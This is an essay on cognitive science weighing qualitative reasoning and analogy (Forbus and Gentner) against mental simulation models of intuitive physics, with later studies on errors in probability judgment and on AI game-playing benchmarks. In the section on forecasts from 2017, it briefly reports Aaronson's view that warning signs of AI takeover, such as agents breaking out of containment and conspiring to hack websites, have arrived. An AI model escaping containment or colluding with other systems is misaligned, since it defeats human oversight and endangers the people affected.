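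Simulation can't by itself explain why a child says that a resting rock has a force inside it, because a physics engine can predict where a ball will go without containing any belief about what force is. But the child may also have a good sense of where the ball will go, since people can catch a ball while holding the wrong theory of force. Both of Forbus and Gentner's results concern knowledge that people put into words, while the tower experiments concern quick judgments of a visible scene. A person could use qualitative representations for the first and simulation for the second.

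Forbus and his colleagues also apply qualitative representations outside physics. Forbus and Hinrichs (2017) treat them as a building block of human concepts in general, including degrees of blame, which people can rank without measuring. Tomai and Forbus modeled judgments of blame in 2008, and Dehghani and colleagues modeled moral choices in the same year. These programs suggest that qualitative representations have many uses, but they don't help decide whether people reason about the physical world qualitatively or with a mental physics engine, since nobody proposed such an engine to explain blame.

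### Probabilities that cannot be right

Later experiments tested simulation more directly. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) looked for a mistake that a simple simulation could not produce. They showed people less than a second of video in which a pink sphere falls toward a hole in some grass while a cannonball flies toward the sphere. People estimated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. At another point, they saw the same scene and estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

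The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it requires the first to happen too. Someone who ran ten mental simulations and counted the results could not get this wrong. If the sphere reached the grass in four of the ten, it was hit and reached the grass in at most four. Yet the 60 participants gave the combined outcome an average probability of 45 percent and the single outcome 37 percent. In a second experiment, with 180 people, three wordings of the question made no difference. In a third, with 100 people and new scenes, the gap was between 4 and 10 percentage points. One set of those scenes showed block towers like those used as evidence for the simulation model.

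Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), including Ullman, who co-wrote the target article, replied in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*. They proposed that people save effort by simulating only the objects that seem relevant. People include the cannonball when a question mentions it, but may leave it out when the question is only about the sphere.

Some made-up numbers show how this produces the mistake. Suppose the cannonball has an 80 percent chance of hitting the sphere, and the sphere reaches the grass 90 percent of the time if hit and 10 percent if not. The chance that the sphere is hit and then reaches the grass is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. The chance that it reaches the grass at all is slightly higher, at 74 percent. But someone who forgets the cannonball will say 10 percent. If people forget it half the time, their average answer is 42 percent, far below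 the 72 percent they give for the combined outcome.

The proposal also predicts when the mistake should shrink. A sphere that starts over the grass will probably land there anyway, so forgetting the cannonball matters less. Bass and colleagues tested this on 60 people with 15 scenes, varying where the sphere started and how directly the cannonball approached. Their model fit the pattern of errors very well with one adjustable number, the chance that people simulate a cannonball the question doesn't mention.

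This explains the mistake without giving up simulation, but it is not direct evidence for simulation. The model takes its other probabilities from the participants' own ratings, such as how likely they thought a hit was. The experiment therefore tests how people combine these judgments, each of which they could have reached by simulation or in some other way. People would also have to pick out the relevant objects before simulating, perhaps using a qualitative description of the scene. The idea is also harder to apply to the block towers, where the extra question concerned the weight of a block already in the tower.

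Other errors look more like the result of mistaken qualitative rules. People consistently overestimate how much an object's mass affects how fast it falls. According to *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (2023), they do so even when they can handle the real objects, so the error is not just a product of paper-and-pencil tests. The rule "the heavier an object is, the faster it falls" has the form of a qualitative proportionality. But a simulation containing the wrong law could make the same error, so we can't tell from the error alone whether people are using a qualitative rule or a simulation.

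It is hard to find an error that would rule out simulation altogether. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, criticize the idea that people compute trajectories precisely from accurate scientific theories. But Battaglia and colleagues had described their engine as approximate from the start, and had suggested that people use simpler rules when a simulation would take too much time or precision. With enough approximations and exceptions, a simulation theory can account for almost any mistake people make, unless its defenders say in advance where the exceptions apply, as Bass and colleagues did for one kind of scene.

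People's successful predictions are just as hard to interpret. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) argues that people have a mental resource specifically for physical prediction, and notes that their predictions match noisy simulations on various tasks. It also allows that rules could do comparably well if they covered general physical behavior instead of particular scenarios. Qualitative process theory aims for rules that general, but a rule that gives only a direction would need some information about amounts to reproduce the graded ratings of the towers. Forbus and Gentner assumed in 1997 that people store some of this information along with qualitative information.

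Several researchers now combine the approaches. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) points out that simulation does not fully explain people's behavior in demanding or unfamiliar conditions, and adds a second process that uses shortcuts. Qualitative rules are one candidate for these shortcuts. To test that, someone would have to give a qualitative program and a simulation the same scenes and compare both with people's answers. The scenes would need to include some like the pot with more heat and more water, where the simulation should give an answer but the qualitative program should be undecided.

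## The target authors' response and what each side has said since

Lake et al. answered all 27 commentaries in a single article, "Ingredients of intelligence", so each got little space. They named Forbus and Gentner three times, once among the critics who felt that the target article "did not embrace symbols deeply enough", once as advocates of relational representations and analogy, and once in an aside distinguishing core knowledge (the expectations about objects and people that infants show very early) from the qualitative reasoning that Forbus and Gentner discuss.

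### A general reply about symbols

The commentators disagreed with one another about whether human thought is symbolic, and Lake et al. didn't take sides. Their main concern was building models of the world, which they thought a symbolic program, a neural network or a hybrid of the two could do.

That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about symbols, but Forbus and Gentner had also made a claim about where people's models come from. Even if a network could build models without explicit symbols, the question of whether it builds them by comparing cases would remain. Forbus's group has built versions of SME that use distributed representations, as Gentner and Forbus mention. The response doesn't address whether people or machines need analogy. It also doesn't discuss any of the systems that Forbus and Gentner had cited as their main evidence, including the Raven's program and the Companion.

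The aside about core knowledge is fair. An infant who expects a ball not to pass through a wall isn't reasoning about how one quantity changes with another, as an adult does when someone turns up a burner. But the aside doesn't answer Forbus and Gentner's claim, because it concerns only what infants know and their claim was about people in general.

### Game engines and remembered examples

Two passages addressed to other commentators are more relevant to the dispute. In one, Lake et al. explain that the game engine in the head is coarse and does not reproduce physics precisely. This brings the two sides closer, because a simulation that tracked only which block rests on which, and which way each one leans, would be a qualitative model. Lake et al. don't say how coarse they think the engine is.

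The other passage is about the suggestion that people reason from stored examples and fragments of theory instead of coherent theories. Lake et al. think people compare stored examples by the structural similarity of their causal models. This view is very close to Gentner's principle of systematicity.

The two views still differ on whether a person must have both causal models before comparing them. Comparing two causal models requires already having both, whereas in SME's heat-flow demonstration the comparison produces the second model. Lake et al.'s remark is compatible with learning about causes in this way, but they don't develop it, and they give no procedure for measuring how similar two causal models are.

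### Forecasts from 2017

Lake et al. did not think scaling up the neural networks of the time would be enough for human-like intelligence. They regarded superintelligence as distant and did not expect its risks to appear suddenly.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its models. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) picks out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Superintelligence involves more than proving theorems, but calling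 it "distant" now looks like a poor forecast.

The expectation about sudden risks has held up somewhat better. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls skeptics saying twenty years ago that we would see warning signs before any AI could take over, such as agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving major mathematical problems. He thinks those signs have now come. He dates the first hints to the Go program AlphaGo, a decade ago, so the change was not sudden, but he also describes a steep acceleration in the summer and fall of 2026.

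Scaling is harder to judge, because developers changed much more than network size. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also credit new architectures and new training methods, including practice at reasoning step by step. They point out that language models learn from trillions of words, while a person learns from an estimated 10 million to 100 million. Neural networks have reached abilities that seemed far off in 2017, but they needed far more data than people do, which was one of Lake et al.'s complaints about the DQN.

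Gershman and Tenenbaum have continued to test machines with video games. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, a 2025 paper that Tenenbaum co-wrote, gives as the reason that a machine must be able to form a model of an unfamiliar domain from little experience if it is to adapt as people do. For *AI GameStore* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues, including Gershman and Tenenbaum, had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games, which people then helped to correct. The 106 participants each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played all 100, and their games paused after every second of play so that the model could choose its next moves and update its notes.

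The best model averaged 8.5 percent of the median human score. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games, and on most of the others they scored between 10 and 30 percent of the human level. They did worst on games that require memory, planning, or working out how the game behaves.

The 8.5 percent is a geometric mean, which weights near-failures heavily. A model that scored 1 percent on 35 games and 25 percent on the other 65 would get about 8 percent by this measure and about 17 percent by an ordinary average. Either figure is far below human performance. But the models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and we can't infer from their scores how the systems that proved the theorems would do.

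### Lake and Tenenbaum move apart

The four authors' neutrality about symbols in 2017 left room for quite different research programs, and Lake and Tenenbaum have since taken different directions.

Lake has moved toward neural networks. In *Whither symbols*, he, Griffiths and their colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between computational and algorithmic explanations. A computational explanation describes the problem a mind is solving and what an ideal solution would look like, while an algorithmic one describes the representations and steps the mind actually uses. They think symbolic systems such as logic and grammar are still useful for computational explanations, but they argue that the traditional evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level has lost its force. That evidence was that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce an endless variety of sentences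 and learn from a few examples, and neural networks now do these things too. For instance, about 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. Networks can also get better at learning from few examples by practicing on many small learning problems, a method called meta-learning.

This is a bigger challenge to Forbus and Gentner than anything in the 2017 response, because structure mapping is a theory about the algorithmic level. If a network without built-in symbols can solve analogies, people's ability to solve them is no longer good evidence for that theory.

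However, Griffiths and colleagues also describe evidence that would still count, such as patterns of error and reaction times. Forbus and Gentner's side has some of both, in the Raven's problems that are hard for both people and the program and in the half-second judgments of reversed metaphors. Griffiths and colleagues also leave open that networks produce these behaviors by implementing symbolic systems, in which case structure mapping could be a good description of what some networks do. Lake still works with structured models, and lists a 2026 preprint on using probabilistic programs to train language models in inductive reasoning.

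Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, is more skeptical of the large networks and doubts that scaling them up is the best route to human-like intelligence. He points to their uneven abilities. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a very hard contest for high school students but less than 75 percent on one for third and fourth graders. He still defends the simulation model of block towers, and writes that AI systems have not matched its accuracy in predicting people's judgments. His evidence is a study from January 2025, so it can't support that claim about the models of late 2026.

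The newer part of his essay matters more for the dispute with Forbus and Gentner. Tenenbaum and his colleagues propose that people don't carry one big model of the world around with them. They put together a small one for each situation, using pieces of earlier models that they recall from similar cases. The prototype of this "model synthesis architecture" answers questions about sports. Suppose it reads that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and has to judge how strong Sam is:

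1. A language model translates the results and the question into code.
2. It brings up relevant background knowledge in ordinary English, such as the idea that stronger athletes tend to put in extra effort.
3. It turns this into a small probabilistic program containing only what the question requires.
4. The program calculates how likely the possible answers are.

If the system is then told that one of the athletes had an energy drink, it can add that to the program. In these cases its judgments were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning on its own.

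Tenenbaum describes the language model's job here as "associative memory, analogical retrieval, and mapping". Analogy, which was missing from the 2017 list of ingredients, now supplies the material for the models. The procedure also resembles the mixture of remembered events and general rules that Forbus and Gentner proposed in 1997. The statement about stronger athletes has the form of a qualitative representation, and the system adds numbers only when it writes the program.

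The agreement is only partial, because Tenenbaum's prototype ends in a numerical calculation that Forbus and Gentner think people can usually do without. The comparison with a plain language model shows that the calculation helps, but not whether the retrieval and mapping work as structure mapping predicts. One way to test this would be to use MAC/FAC for retrieval and SME for mapping, and see whether the prototype's answers come closer to people's.

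### Gentner and Forbus on data and inspection

Forbus discussed AI and the development of SME on the STEM-Talk podcast in May 2025 (*Episode 181*). In an article that December, he and Gentner still called analogy a core mechanism of human cognition, though they added in a note that they don't claim structured representations are the only kind people use.

They call it an "open question" whether generative AI can do analogical processing without a symbol system attached to it, but they cite none of the studies that had tested language models on analogies. Those studies had already gone some way toward settling whether the models can answer analogies correctly, though it was still open whether they do so by aligning relations.

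Gentner and Forbus also claim three advantages for analogical learning over deep learning. It can take in examples one at a time, it needs less data, and people can inspect what it has learned. For the second claim they cite a 2025 journal article that had appeared as a preprint the year before. In it, Forbus, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Primal Sketch*, describe a system in which image-processing programs, some of them neural networks, pick out shapes and objects for CogSketch and SAGE to work on. One of their tests uses the same handwritten digits that Lake et al. had discussed:

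| Program | Training images per digit | Passes through the images | % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 10 | 1 | 54.9 |
| Analogy | 100 | 1 | 76.2 |
| Analogy | 500 | 1 | 85.0 |
| LeNet-5 | 1,500 | 20 | 98.3 |
| LeNet-5 | 6,000 | 20 | 99.2 |

The analogy program learns something from very few images, but its accuracy levels off after 500 per digit, well below that of LeNet-5, a neural network from 1998. The table doesn't compare the two programs on the same number of images. Forbus and colleagues say that LeNet-5 performs at chance with fewer than 1,000 training examples. That is surprising, because small networks of this type can usually recognize most digits after training on 1,000 images, so the training settings may explain the result. The analogy program also falls far short of a person, who can learn an unfamiliar character from one example.

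The second test favors analogy more clearly. It uses pictures from children's coloring books, with ten examples for each of 19 kinds of animal or object. The best analogy program got 37.4 percent right. ResNet50, a network from 2015, got 21.1 percent with earlier training on other images and 10.5 percent without it. ResNet50's scores equal 4 and 2 correct out of 19, so it may have been tested on only one picture per category. Forbus and colleagues didn't test a current vision-language model on these pictures.

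What counts as data also matters. CogSketch's designers gave it a vocabulary of edges, shapes and spatial relations, while a neural network has to learn its equivalent from examples. For photographs, CogSketch relies on neural networks to find the objects, and newer work with it on diagrams uses a network trained on more than a billion outlines from 11 million images. Analogy may need few examples once it has good descriptions, but a fair comparison would include the data and design work needed to produce those descriptions.

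The claim about inspection is better supported. From labeled photographs, the system learned a description of "wears" that a person can read. In that description, the thing worn overlaps the wearer, is small by comparison, and is most likely pants, shoes, jeans or shorts. Such descriptions can still be inaccurate. When people had already marked and labeled the objects, the system recovered about 52 percent of the relations within its first 50 guesses, which ranked it in the middle of earlier systems. When a neural network had to find the objects, the figure fell to 16 percent.
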